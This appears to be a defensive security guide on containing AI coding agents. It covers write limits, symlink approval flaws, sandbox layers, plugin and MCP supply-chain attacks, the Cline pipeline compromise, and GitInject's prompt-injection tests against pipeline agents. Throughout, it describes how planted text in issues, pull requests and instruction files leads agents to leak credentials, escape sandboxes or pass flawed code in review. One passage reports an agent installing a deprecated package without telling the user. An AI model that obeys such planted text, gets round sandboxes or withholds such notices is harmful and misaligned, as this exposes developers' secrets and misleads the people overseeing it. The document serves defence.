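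The argument continued in November, when *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026) reported a security researcher's claim that Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor still hid a symbolic link's real destination, although the command-line version now showed it. Anthropic reportedly answered that the prompt is a sufficient safeguard and that the details displayed in it are not part of the security control. The researcher asked why the tool requests approval to follow a link at all if opening a folder means trusting every link inside it. The researcher also described an attacker taking over a colleague's account and adding a link to the shared repository. This account is second-hand, but the scenario is a problem for Anthropic's argument because the developer trusted the folder before the link existed.

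The newsletter AppSec Santa argues that Anthropic's position is defensible because an agent acts on the authority of whoever gave it the folder, but notes that the remaining risk falls on the operator. Anthropic is entitled to decide what it counts as a vulnerability, but a team that relies on approval still needs the prompt to name the right file, and should test that it does in each version of the tool its developers use.

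### The restrictions and what they cost

The simplest limit is to let the agent write only inside the project folder. The agent then cannot change login keys, other projects or user-wide memory, provided that the limit also applies to the harness's built-in tools. Work that spans several projects needs either a wider workspace or separate sessions. Sandboxes also have flaws. OSV's *GHSA vp62 r36r 9xqp* records one in Claude Code in which a sandboxed command and the unsandboxed application could together write outside the workspace, though neither could alone.

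**Protected paths.** Many dangerous files sit inside the workspace, so the team needs a second rule that blocks changes to them or requires approval. Each protected file adds interruptions to legitimate work, and the list goes out of date when a harness starts loading a new file. It is safer to name the folders where the agent can write freely and require approval everywhere else. This produces more prompts at first, but if the team overlooks a dangerous file, the agent has to wait for approval before changing it, which helps prevent a breach.

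The rule must also cover creating new files, because a new file can override a protected one. Codex, for example, ignores AGENTS.md if there is an override file beside it. The rule must apply to every way of writing to files. The security company Adversa AI found that some agents' editing tools flagged sensitive files, but a plain copy command got past the check because the permission prompt was based on the command's text and not its effect. Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks* reports that changing directory once bypassed Claude Code's protection of the folder that holds its memory files. If the agent can run commands, the operating system should enforce the rule. For instance, the agent could run under an account that cannot write to the protected files.

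Before writing to a file, the harness should resolve any symbolic links in its path, apply its rules to the real destination, and show that destination in any approval prompt. Wiz recommends this, and also recommends that the harness clearly warn the user when the destination is outside the workspace and write nothing until the user approves. Rules that forbid access should also apply to the real destination. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) describes how Claude Code could reach a forbidden file through a link, and GCVE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026) reports the same kind of flaw four months later. Developers whose projects legitimately use links to share folders will have to approve those destinations by name, which is a modest amount of extra work. If a tool doesn't show the destination, a developer can look it up in a terminal before approving,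 though few will do this for every prompt.

Making instruction, skill and memory files read-only stops an agent from saving a stranger's text there and later treating it as trusted guidance. It also stops the agent from recording useful things, such as the command that runs the tests, so a person has to add them. Teams that want automatic memory could confine it to one project and review it regularly, accepting some risk of cross-scope escalation in return for convenience.

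**Review of diffs.** A diff shows line by line what changed. Reading it before the change takes effect can catch attacks and mistakes, but this takes time, and reviewers may skim long diffs. An ordinary Git diff also omits files that Git is configured to ignore and everything outside the repository. A separate list of changed files that can be executed or that contain instructions would help reviewers find the most important changes.

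Git can restore any committed file, so it is the easiest protection against an agent that damages good code. It cannot recover uncommitted work, so the developer should commit before the session starts. It also cannot undo the effects of running a changed script. If the agent can run Git commands, the developer needs a copy of the history on another machine.

### A sample project

Suppose a team maintains a small online shop and lets an agent edit its code on a developer's machine. The harness is Claude Code. The team decides that the agent can write freely to three folders and sets these rules:

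| File or folder | What happens to it later | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| `src/` | Runs when someone starts the shop or its tests | Write freely; review the diff |
| `tests/` | Decides whether a change appears correct | Write freely; list changes separately in the review |
| `docs/` | People may copy commands from it | Write freely; review any commands |
| `package.json` | Can run scripts during installation | Ask each time |
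| `build.sh` | Runs at every build | Ask each time |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | The editor may run it when the project opens | Block |
| `.git/hooks/` | Runs when a developer commits | Block |
| `CLAUDE.md` and `.claude/skills/` | Steer later sessions | Read-only |
| `.claude/settings.json` | Sets the agent's permissions | Block |
| `images`, a link to a folder outside the project | Other projects use the same pictures | Block, because the real destination is outside |
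| Anything else | Unknown | Ask each time |

The developer asks the agent to fix a rounding error in the checkout. The agent edits one file in `src/` and one in `tests/` without needing approval. It then proposes a package for exact decimal arithmetic, which means changing `package.json`, so the harness prompts the developer for approval. The developer checks the package's name and approves. Finally, the agent tries to add a note about rounding to `CLAUDE.md`. The harness blocks the edit, and the agent puts the note in its closing message so the developer can decide whether to copy it into the file.

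The whole task requires one approval and perhaps one manual copy. A task that reorganised the build would require far more, so the team might allow changes to `build.sh` for that session only, on condition that nobody runs the script until a person has read it. The folders that the agent can change without approval still carry some risk. Code in `src/` runs as soon as the agent or the developer starts the tests, so these rules protect the machine only if the tests run in an environment that limits what they can access.

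## Allowing commands and code to run

If the online shop's team lets its agent both edit and run tests, the agent can run any program it can write.

By default, a program started by an AI agent runs under the developer's account. The operating system doesn't distinguish a command the developer typed from one the agent requested, so the program can open the developer's files, including login keys and other projects. It also receives the shell's environment variables, which are named settings that often hold passwords and service keys. It can connect to the internet and to any internal server the developer's machine can reach, and it can use sessions that are already logged in. For example, a command-line tool for a cloud service usually stores a token on disk so the developer doesn't have to log in each time, and other programs under the same account can use that token too.

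### Lists of permitted commands

Many harnesses let a team list the commands that an agent can run without approval. This spares developers many prompts and prevents some accidents, but it is weak protection against an attacker because a command's name reveals little about what the command will do. An interpreter such as Python runs any code it receives. Build tools and test runners execute the project's own files. Even Git can start other programs if a repository's settings specify them. *It Escaped Three Times* (2026), a news digest from the security vendor Pixee, reports that Manifold Security found eight flaws of this kind across seven command-line coding agents, and that four had no patch on 1 September.

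Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a flaw in Cursor that let an attacker tamper with the environment in which the agent's commands ran. A normally harmless command, such as one that shows a project's Git branches, could then carry out the attacker's instructions. The list of allowed commands helped the attacker because it let Cursor run the command without asking the user.

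Package managers are especially risky because installing a package can run its author's code. The same article reports that a compromised version of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to connect to language models, was available for three hours in March 2026, and that people and automated systems downloaded it nearly 47,000 times. A malicious package can also have valid provenance, a signed record of where and how it was built. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes one such release, which stole cloud credentials on installation.

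### Mozilla 0DIN's clean repository

Reading the code before running it doesn't always prevent an attack either. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (2026), by Hall and Engelbrecht of 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme, describes a repository that contained no malicious code. The harmful instructions arrived over the network only when the project's setup script ran. A developer asked Claude Code to get the project working, and the agent ran the script while fixing an ordinary setup error. This gave the attacker an interactive command line under the developer's account, with access to every key in the environment variables.

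Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including the contents of any script and anything the script downloads. This would help with scripts, but an attacker can change a download after the agent displays it and before the script fetches it again. They also recommend that developers treat setup instructions in an unfamiliar repository as untrusted code, whatever the agent advises. This is a stronger protection, and in practice it means running the setup where it can do little harm. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but Hall and Engelbrecht don't report how often it works.

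### The layers of a sandbox

A sandbox limits what a running command can do, so it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the command's behaviour. A complete sandbox has four layers, which protect files, other processes, the network and credentials.

**File isolation** sets which files a command can read and which it can change. Both limits are necessary, because a sandbox that restricts only writing leaves login keys readable. The agent must also have no control over these limits. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two flaws in Cursor through which planted text in a web result or an MCP server's reply could lead its agent to write outside the project. In the first, the agent could choose a command's working folder, and Cursor made that folder writable without checking that it belonged to the project, so the agent was in effect setting part of its own boundary. In the second, Cursor tried to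 find the real destination of each write, but if that check failed, it trusted the original path and allowed the write.

Either flaw could let an attacker disable the sandbox and run commands with the developer's full access. The developer wouldn't have seen a permission prompt, because Cursor relied on the sandbox instead of asking about each command. Version 3.0, released on 2 April 2026, fixed both flaws. Designers can guard against similar ones by setting the sandbox's boundary outside the agent's control, blocking any write whose destination the harness can't establish, and stopping sandboxed commands from changing the sandbox's own files.

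Cursor initially rejected both reports, saying its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers. Ravia appealed to the company's security team, which reopened them. The flaws later received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Even a legitimate server for bug reports passes on text from strangers, so Cursor's first answer would make sense only if developers used only servers whose content they trusted.

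**Process isolation** keeps a command from controlling programs outside the sandbox, and it must also cover every program the command starts. It usually fails when a more privileged program acts on the command's behalf, which is another example of a confused deputy. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73218* records a flaw in Cursor for macOS that let a sandboxed agent use container software on the same machine to reach the user's home folder and run commands outside the sandbox. Version 3.0.0 fixed it. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73217* records a related flaw, in which an editor extension running outside the sandbox executed a file that the agent could replace. Version 3.1.2 fixed it. A team can guard against both kinds of flaw by denying the sandbox access to container services and making sure that nothing outside the sandbox runs files the agent has changed.

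**Network isolation** blocks all outbound traffic except to addresses the team has approved. It has to cover DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses, because a lookup can carry a little data to an attacker's server. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw, fixed by Anthropic in 2025, that let a hijacked agent leak keys through DNS requests without the user's approval. In the 0DIN demonstration, DNS carried instructions in from the attacker.

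An approved address can also receive stolen data. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes an attack called ContextCrush, in which poisoned documentation included instructions for a coding agent to copy local files into a GitHub issue. Blocking GitHub would stop most developers from working. A team can instead run the agent's code without access to GitHub and let a separate program outside the sandbox fetch and push changes. The team can also provide a local package mirror that only serves downloads. The mirror needs its own limits, because OpenAI's agents used a package service to get around their network restrictions in July 2026.

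Credentials belong outside the sandbox. If a task needs a service, a small program outside the sandbox can check each request and add the key before forwarding it. The code inside can then use the service without being able to copy the key, although it can still misuse the service while the session lasts. Alternatively, each session can have its own short-lived key, with the risk that an attacker might take it.

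Rapid7's *CVE-2026-61613* shows that running an agent in a container does not necessarily protect credentials kept inside it. Cursor's cloud agents ran in containers on remote machines, which presumably protected developers' laptops. But a malicious web page open in the agent's browser could connect to a control service inside the container and run code there, giving the attacker access to the session's files, credentials and GitHub tokens. Cursor fixed the flaw on 31 March 2026 by requiring authentication for the control service.

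### File limits and egress limits depend on each other

The shop's agent has to read the source code to work on it. If the sandbox confines the agent to the project folder but leaves the network open, a planted instruction can make the agent send out the code, along with any customer data or passwords left in the test files, even when the file limits work as intended.

The reverse arrangement blocks the network but leaves the developer's whole account open. No data can leave during the session, but a command could alter a file that the developer's shell runs at the next login. That file would then run outside the sandbox with normal network access. A command could also damage the developer's other projects without using the network.

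Even with both limits in place, code inside the sandbox could write private data into an ordinary project file, and the data would leak when someone pushed the change to a public repository. A reviewer may catch this in the diff, but keeping secrets out of the folder altogether is safer.

### Where to run the code

A team can enforce these layers in several kinds of environment. The main technical difference is how much each one shares with the developer's machine, especially whether it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to files and hardware.

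| Environment | Strength | Cost | What often breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Shares the kernel and usually the developer's account, so a gap in the rules can expose both | Starts at once and needs little memory | Tools that store settings or caches outside the project; programs with sandboxes of their own |
| Container | Has its own view of files and processes but shares the host's kernel | Somebody must build its contents and keep them up to date | Desktop applications; builds for another operating system; tasks that start more containers |
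| Virtual machine | Has its own kernel, so an attacker must also defeat the virtualisation software | Reserves memory and disk space; starts more slowly | Graphics cards and other hardware; quick file sharing with the editor |
| Disposable remote machine | Keeps the code off the developer's machine, and the team destroys it after the task | Rental fees, network delay and copying work in and out | Offline work; files not yet uploaded; access to internal services |

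The ranking holds only if the team configures each environment equally well. A container with the developer's home folder attached protects less than a carefully configured operating-system sandbox, and a permanent production key stolen from a disposable machine still works after the machine is deleted. A virtual machine's extra isolation isn't absolute either. According to Pixee, the security firm Trail of Bits told a specialised model, GPT 5.6-Cyber, to break out of one, and it succeeded three times. An ordinary coding agent isn't told to do this, but the result is a reason to keep valuable credentials off the host as well.

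Teams also have to decide whether to run the agent's harness inside the sandbox. Running the whole harness inside confines all of its built-in tools, but code in the sandbox might steal the key the harness uses to reach the model. Willison (2026) describes an "external sandbox" pattern, in which the harness stays outside and sends code to a separate sandbox to run, keeping its credentials away from that code. This works only if all of the harness's tools act through the sandbox. A built-in editing tool that writes directly to the developer's disk would bypass it, just as MCP servers fall outside Codex's sandbox.

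For routine work on its own code, the shop's team could use a container. The team would install the packages first, then close the network and let the agent run tests against a copy of the project. Tests that contact the payment provider would fail, so the team could replace the provider with a local imitation, or allow network access only to the provider's test address, with a key that can't move real money. The agent should work on an unfamiliar repository like 0DIN's in a virtual machine or on a disposable remote machine, with no credentials on it. Build machines need a sandbox too, and the secrets at risk there belong to the whole team.

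### MCP servers, skills and plugins are code

A sound boundary around an agent can still fail if somebody installs a malicious component where the boundary doesn't restrict it. A local MCP server usually runs under the developer's account. A skill may contain only text, but the agent follows that text with all its own permissions. A plugin can bundle skills, servers and scripts into one installation. All three need the same review as any other software from an unknown source.

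Ox Security, a software-security vendor, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, drawn from two package registries (npm and PyPI), MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* gives the results for the components that Ox flagged as suspicious:

| Finding | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning (malicious instructions in a tool's description) | 22% | 26% |
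| Code that runs on installation or loading | 16% | 0% |

These are shares of flagged items, so the share of all MCP servers that contain prompt injection could be far below 22%. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the number flagged. Automated flags can also be wrong. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes a search for vulnerabilities in MCP servers, a different target from Ox's. One AI agent flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities, and a second removed obvious errors, leaving just over 15,000. A third then checked a random sample of 2,287 and considered only 438 of them, about 19%, to be vulnerabilities.

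Comparing the items Ox flagged with each other is more informative than looking at the absolute numbers. A scanner that looks for code that runs on installation would have found nothing in the flagged skills, yet 44% of them contained instructions for agents to send data out. Limits on outbound network traffic would block much of that data transfer even if every scanner missed the instructions.

Ox also found that 67% of the MCP servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where a customer can't inspect the code or tell when it changes. In addition, 82% were malicious in the first version Ox saw, so a system that only checks for suspicious updates would miss them. Other components become malicious later. According to Help Net Security, the developer of the postmark-mcp package released fifteen clean versions before adding a line that stole data. Established projects can also be compromised.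 Zanki (2026) reports in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* that a memory plugin for the agent OpenClaw began stealing developers' secrets in September after attackers compromised it. A team therefore has to review a component when it is new and again whenever it changes.

Sometimes the agent chooses which component to install. Glow Labs examined sessions in which a coding agent installed or suggested an outdated MCP server. In 98% of them, the agent appears to have taken the server's name from the model's training data, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). Glow looked only at sessions with this problem, so the figure doesn't show how common it is. One of the servers lets an agent control a web browser. It has a flaw that lets an attacker use prompt injection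 to run any command and take over the machine, even if the developer approved only browsing. The maintainers archived the project in May 2025 and won't fix the flaw.

Telling the agent to check first doesn't solve the problem. In one session, the agent looked up a package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without mentioning the notice to the user. Glow suggests using hooks, which many harnesses support, to run a check before each command. A team could use a hook to refuse any component that isn't on an approved list, though developers would have to wait when they wanted something new.

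### Plugin4Shell

After reviewing a component, a team can pin it so that the harness installs only the reviewed version. Without a pin, a harness may fetch the newest version of an MCP server every time the agent starts. For a plugin stored in Git, the pin is a commit hash, a long identifier that Git calculates from the version's contents and history, so different code has a different hash.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that four major coding agents requested a plugin's pinned version but never verified that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit an ambiguity in how Git looks up versions to deliver different code, while the plugin still appeared to be pinned. Reviewing the plugin and pinning its version could not prevent this. The agents also needed to compare the fingerprint of the delivered code with the pinned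 one and stop if they differed.

Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace approved a new version of a plugin, the attacker's code could therefore reach people who already had the plugin, without any action on their part. AIR, which sells products for vetting such add-ons, built working demonstrations against all four agents and told the vendors in June. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) gives their responses:

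| Agent | Response at publication |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix |
| Gemini CLI | No fix; Google has deprecated the product |

GitHub answered that its platform rejects the misleading version names the attack depends on. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. GitHub's rule does protect Copilot users who install plugins only from GitHub, so restricting plugins to GitHub is a reasonable stopgap. It doesn't help users of Gemini CLI, where the flaw takes a different form, and they should move to an agent that is maintained.

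Pinning also delays security fixes until somebody reviews the new version. A team could let new releases age for a few days before approving them. The LiteLLM backdoor lasted three hours, so even a one-day wait would have avoided it. The team would have to make an exception for urgent fixes.

### What a buyer should check

Vendors use the word "sandbox" for products with very different coverage. A buyer should ask for answers about the exact version and operating system its developers will use:

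- **Is the sandbox on by default, and can an administrator lock it on?** Adversa AI found that Claude Code's is off until the user enables it. If the sandbox can't start, the harness should refuse to run the command.
- **Which tools does it cover?** The answer should name the built-in file tools, MCP servers, hooks and editor extensions, as well as the command line.
- **Who can change the boundary?** Neither the agent nor any file in the project should be able to widen it.
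- **Can commands read files outside the project?** If they can, the buyer should find out which ones and whether the team can forbid it.
- **Does it block the network unless the team allows an address?** This should include DNS and services on the same machine.
- **Where are the credentials?** A cloud product should be able to list every token that code in a session can reach.
- **Does the harness verify the components it installs?** It should check the delivered code against the pin and let the team control updates.
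- **What does the vendor refuse to treat as a vulnerability?** Cursor's first response to DuneSlide turned on this, as did Anthropic's to GhostApproval. A buyer should get the threat model in writing, together with the vendor's record of how quickly it ships fixes.

A team can make up for some missing features by running the whole product in a container or virtual machine that the team controls, with its own network rules. This doesn't fix flaws in the vendor's plugin installer. If the vendor won't fix them, the team has to do without plugins or choose another product.

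## Allowing changes to repositories and build pipelines

A coding agent on a laptop usually starts when its owner types a request, but a stranger can start one in a build pipeline by filing an issue or opening a pull request. That agent may be able to access the credentials used to publish the project's releases. Many projects now have an agent in their pipeline. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a September 2026 search of GitHub's public code found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's pipeline agent, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's.

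### Triggers and tokens

On GitHub, a workflow is a file in the repository that lists the steps of an automated job and the events that trigger it. When one of those events happens, GitHub starts a machine called a runner and gives the job a token for the repository. A typical job checks out the code, which means copying it onto the runner, and then builds it, tests it or hands it to an agent. What a stranger can reach depends largely on the trigger:

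| What the stranger does | Trigger | What the job holds |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a pull request from a fork (a personal copy of the repository) | `pull_request` | A read-only token and none of the repository's secrets |
| Opens the same pull request | `pull_request_target` | The main repository's token and secrets, and read access to its build cache |
| Files an issue or comments on one | `issues` or `issue_comment` | Whatever token permissions and secrets the project has configured |

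GitHub restricts `pull_request` jobs because they run the workflow file from the pull request, which a stranger may have written. A `pull_request_target` job runs the main repository's workflow file, so GitHub trusts it like a job that a collaborator started. According to an older edition of GitHub's token reference, the job's token can write to the repository even when the pull request comes from a public fork.

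An agent needs a key to call its model, and teams normally store that key as a secret, which a `pull_request` job from a fork can't use. Isbarov and colleagues therefore consider `pull_request_target`, which gives the job access to secrets, the natural choice for projects that want to review outside contributions automatically. The trigger is safe as long as the job only inspects the proposed code, but running that code exposes the project's secrets to whoever wrote it, a mistake known as a "pwn request".

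GitHub has made this mistake harder to make. In *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), it announced that `pull_request_target` jobs would always take their workflow file from the default branch, so an attacker could no longer pick an old branch with a vulnerable workflow file. On 18 June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a checkout step that refuses common unsafe patterns, and planned to extend the refusal to all supported versions in July. The refusal also covers some jobs that start after another workflow has handled a pull request, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. GitHub also lets `pull_request_target` jobs read the default branch's cache but not write to it. These measures restrict the code a stranger can run, but an agent with a shell can do harm after merely reading a stranger's text.

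The trigger can also block an attack that would otherwise work. Isbarov and colleagues planted instructions in a test's error message, where an agent that repairs failed builds would read them. When they ran the attack from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs, and anyone who installed the software by that label would have received that code. The job never started when they ran the attack from a fork, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow checks for. A team should therefore test each trigger from an outsider's account.

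### The Cline compromise

On 21 December 2025, the company behind the coding agent Cline added a workflow that started Claude on every new issue. Rizwan (2026) gives the company's account in *Post-mortem*. The workflow's token could read the repository and write to issues but not push code. However, the workflow accepted issues from any GitHub user and gave Claude a shell. It also inserted each issue's title into the prompt, so a title could contain instructions that led Claude to run an attacker's code on the runner.

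From there, an attacker could reach a release through the build cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded packages so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. The triage job shared its cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. An attacker could replace the cached packages with altered ones, which the nightly job would then run with access to the publishing tokens. Limiting the triage job's own token did not prevent this.

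The nightly tokens could also publish ordinary releases, because two of the marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline used the same package on the npm package registry for both kinds of release. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, explains this in *Clinejection*.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. He followed up three times and received only a ticket number, so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but somebody deleted the wrong npm token. The company checked a management page, which showed no active tokens, but the page didn't display the exposed one.

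The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they held working credentials for Cline, and he passed the warning on. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token. On 17 February, someone used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later and revoked the token.

An attacker with a publishing token can release a new version of a package without further access to its repository. The registry then offers that version to everyone who installs or updates the package, including other companies' build machines. Version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool contained one new installation script, which installed the agent OpenClaw. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate by the security company StepSecurity that this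 version was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. Cline had recently celebrated five million installations, and its editor extension can update automatically, so the damage could have been far greater if Cline had not correctly replaced the extension's publishing tokens.

Rizwan says that no malicious code reached any user, since OpenClaw is a legitimate project, but OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the release as malicious code. OSV's label is more useful to defenders because an intruder's script ran on people's machines without their consent and could have installed anything.

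Neither Rizwan nor Khan identifies the issue used in the attack. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the triage agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. In an update quoted by the AI Incident Database, he stresses that he ran his own demonstration on a copy of the repository. The route through the triage agent existed and a publishing token leaked, so the two are probably connected, but this is unproven.

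Cline has since removed the triage agent and stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived npm token with a system that links each release to a specific workflow run. Staff must now confirm that an old credential has stopped working. Khan recommends publishing nightly test versions under a separate package name and account, so that a stolen nightly token cannot publish a real release.

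### GitInject's live tests

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to find out which attacks work on pipeline agents in general. For each run, the tool creates a temporary repository, installs a real workflow and submits the attack. When the job finishes, it checks the outcome and deletes the repository. Live runs matter because the results depend on runner details that simulated benchmarks leave out.

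The researchers tested eleven attack scenarios on workflows for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline. They used the published configurations but changed Gemini's trigger to `pull_request_target`, so that workflow runs triggered by pull requests from forks could access the model's API key. Google documents this option with a security warning. They ran each scenario five times against each model they tested it on.

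The attacks aimed to steal credentials, make a reviewer overlook a flaw, list the owner's private repositories or run up the bill for the model. Software checked the repository for traces such as a leaked token. A language model judged whether a review had missed the planted flaw, and the researchers checked each of its verdicts. Of 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded against at least one model. Every provider was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated high severity.

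### Pull request text and instruction files

A stranger's pull request can carry instructions to the agent reviewing it in two ways. The workflow inserts the pull request's description into the prompt as material for the task. The proposed changes can also include a new or altered instruction file. After the job checks out the proposal, the harness loads this file as trusted guidance before the review begins. This second route is a form of context privilege escalation that doesn't require the agent to copy anything.

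The results for the two routes differ sharply. The table counts the attacks that worked, and leaves out those that only run up the bill:

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Instruction file in a pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
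| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but seven followed the instruction files. One paired test used the same instruction, which told the agent to retrieve the key that Gemini's harness uses to call the model, and changed only where it appeared. The instruction failed in all five runs against each of three Gemini models when it was in the pull request's description, but succeeded every time when it was in an instruction file.

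Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, which suggests that training or other changes to a model can help. But both attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study. Isbarov and colleagues consider two attacks per model too few to establish a trend. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and the providers may have changed their products after the researchers reported the flaws.

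A zero in the table is weak evidence of safety, because an attack that failed five times out of five could still have a true success rate as high as 43% (the upper end of the paper's 95% confidence interval). Rewording the attacks made no difference in a further check on Sonnet 4.5, where all 20 reworded instruction files succeeded and all 20 reworded descriptions failed. But when Khan tested his planted issue title on a copy of Cline's workflow, Claude Opus 4.5 followed it in every attempt. His workflow, wording and model all differed from the paper's, but his result means a team can't assume that Claude models of that generation won't follow instructions in issues.

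The harm a stolen token can do also depends on the trigger. In the paper's threat model, the token can write to the repository, but GitHub gives a `pull_request` job from a fork only a read-only token. Stealing that token from a public project would achieve little. A corrupted review does the same harm under either trigger.

In `pull_request_target` jobs, GitHub's newer checkout step refuses to fetch the fork's files, so it should keep a stranger's instruction file off the runner. Isbarov and colleagues don't report testing this. The step would not help under `pull_request`, where checking out the proposed changes is normal.

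### GitLab and Hugging Face

Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the Claude Code attacks on GitLab, another code-hosting service, and on Hugging Face. On GitHub, GitLab and Hugging Face, an instruction file led the agent to leak a token and to overlook a flaw in all five runs. Any platform that puts the proposal's files where the harness looks for instructions could have this weakness.

Both attacks failed on GitHub and GitLab when placed in ordinary pull request text. On Hugging Face, the token theft succeeded all five times and the attack on the review succeeded once. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives the pull request description the same authority as an instruction file, but they did not examine its inner workings to check. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results don't apply to GitLab's own AI product.

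### Adding defences one at a time

Nine of GitInject's eleven attacks arrive by pull request, and all nine succeed against a public project that has an agent review every outside pull request and has no defences. Four steal a credential, three through an instruction file and one through the pull request's description. Another four corrupt the review, again three through an instruction file and one through the description. The ninth increases the project's model bill.

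Isbarov and colleagues measured each defence against these nine attacks and against five ordinary review tasks, such as spotting a missing test or checking a security fix:

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Stop the checkout step from saving the token | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
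| Run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove the agent's power to merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Cheap set: the first three defences together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Full set: the cheap set and the author filter | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

The project should start with the checkout step, which by default saves the job's token in the local copy of the repository so that later Git commands can use it. An agent that can read files can read the token too. Setting `persist-credentials: false` stops the step from saving the token. This prevents three thefts and breaks none of the five tasks, so Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository, with or without an agent. Six attacks still work, including the theft of Gemini's model key, which the checkout step never handles.

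Next, the project takes away the agent's shell commands. This stops the theft of the model key, but the agent can no longer do a review task that needs a shell. The paper doesn't report a result for these two defences together, but the five attacks that still work under tool restriction also work under the checkout setting, so five should remain. Four of them corrupt the review, which requires no commands because the agent only has to leave out a flaw.

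The third defence is to delete all Markdown files from the runner before the agent starts, which removes the stranger's `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` or `GEMINI.md`. The remaining attacks are a description that persuades the agent to approve the change, and the attack that runs up the bill. The agent still completes four tasks. Tool restriction and file removal each make the agent fail one task when used alone, so it is presumably the same task. Isbarov and colleagues recommend this low-overhead set of defences as the baseline for projects that accept outside contributions.

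Removing Markdown also hides the project's genuine guidance and any changes to its documentation. It doesn't remove instructions in other formats. For example, Gemini's harness can load commands from TOML configuration files, and Anthropic's pipeline agent supports custom tools written in Python or TypeScript. The researchers did not test these formats, but a team should exclude them from untrusted proposals too.

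The attack that runs up the project's bill is less serious. The attacker writes a very long pull request description to make the agent read and write as much as possible. Each request costs the project about $1.11, or about $0.32 if the model refuses, so a hundred would cost between $32 and $111. The workflow could limit the damage by rejecting very long descriptions before it calls the model, but this would also block some legitimate requests.

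Finally, the project could run the agent only for authors on a trusted list. This stops the two remaining attacks, but the agent now completes only three of the five tasks, and outside contributors get no automatic review. If the project adopted the agent to handle outside contributions, the filter defeats that purpose. The filter also stopped every attack partly because all the attacks tested came from people outside the list. An attacker's instruction file would still work if someone had merged it before the team added the filter.

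The fractions apply only to this set of attacks and can't be used to predict how often a real attacker would succeed. They are mainly useful for showing which defence stops which kind of attack. No easy defence prevents a persuasive description from misleading the agent's review, so a person has to check what the agent approves.

### Advisory-only reviews

Many teams let an agent comment on pull requests but not merge them. In GitInject's tests, all nine attacks still achieved their original goals under this restriction. The agent ran with the same credentials as before, so it could still leak them. The restriction also did not improve the quality of the review.

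In one test, a pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret values. The pull request also included an instruction file that excluded this kind of check from the reviewer's duties. Claude reported some minor problems and described the comparison as properly handled. When the researchers removed the instruction file, Claude found the flaw.

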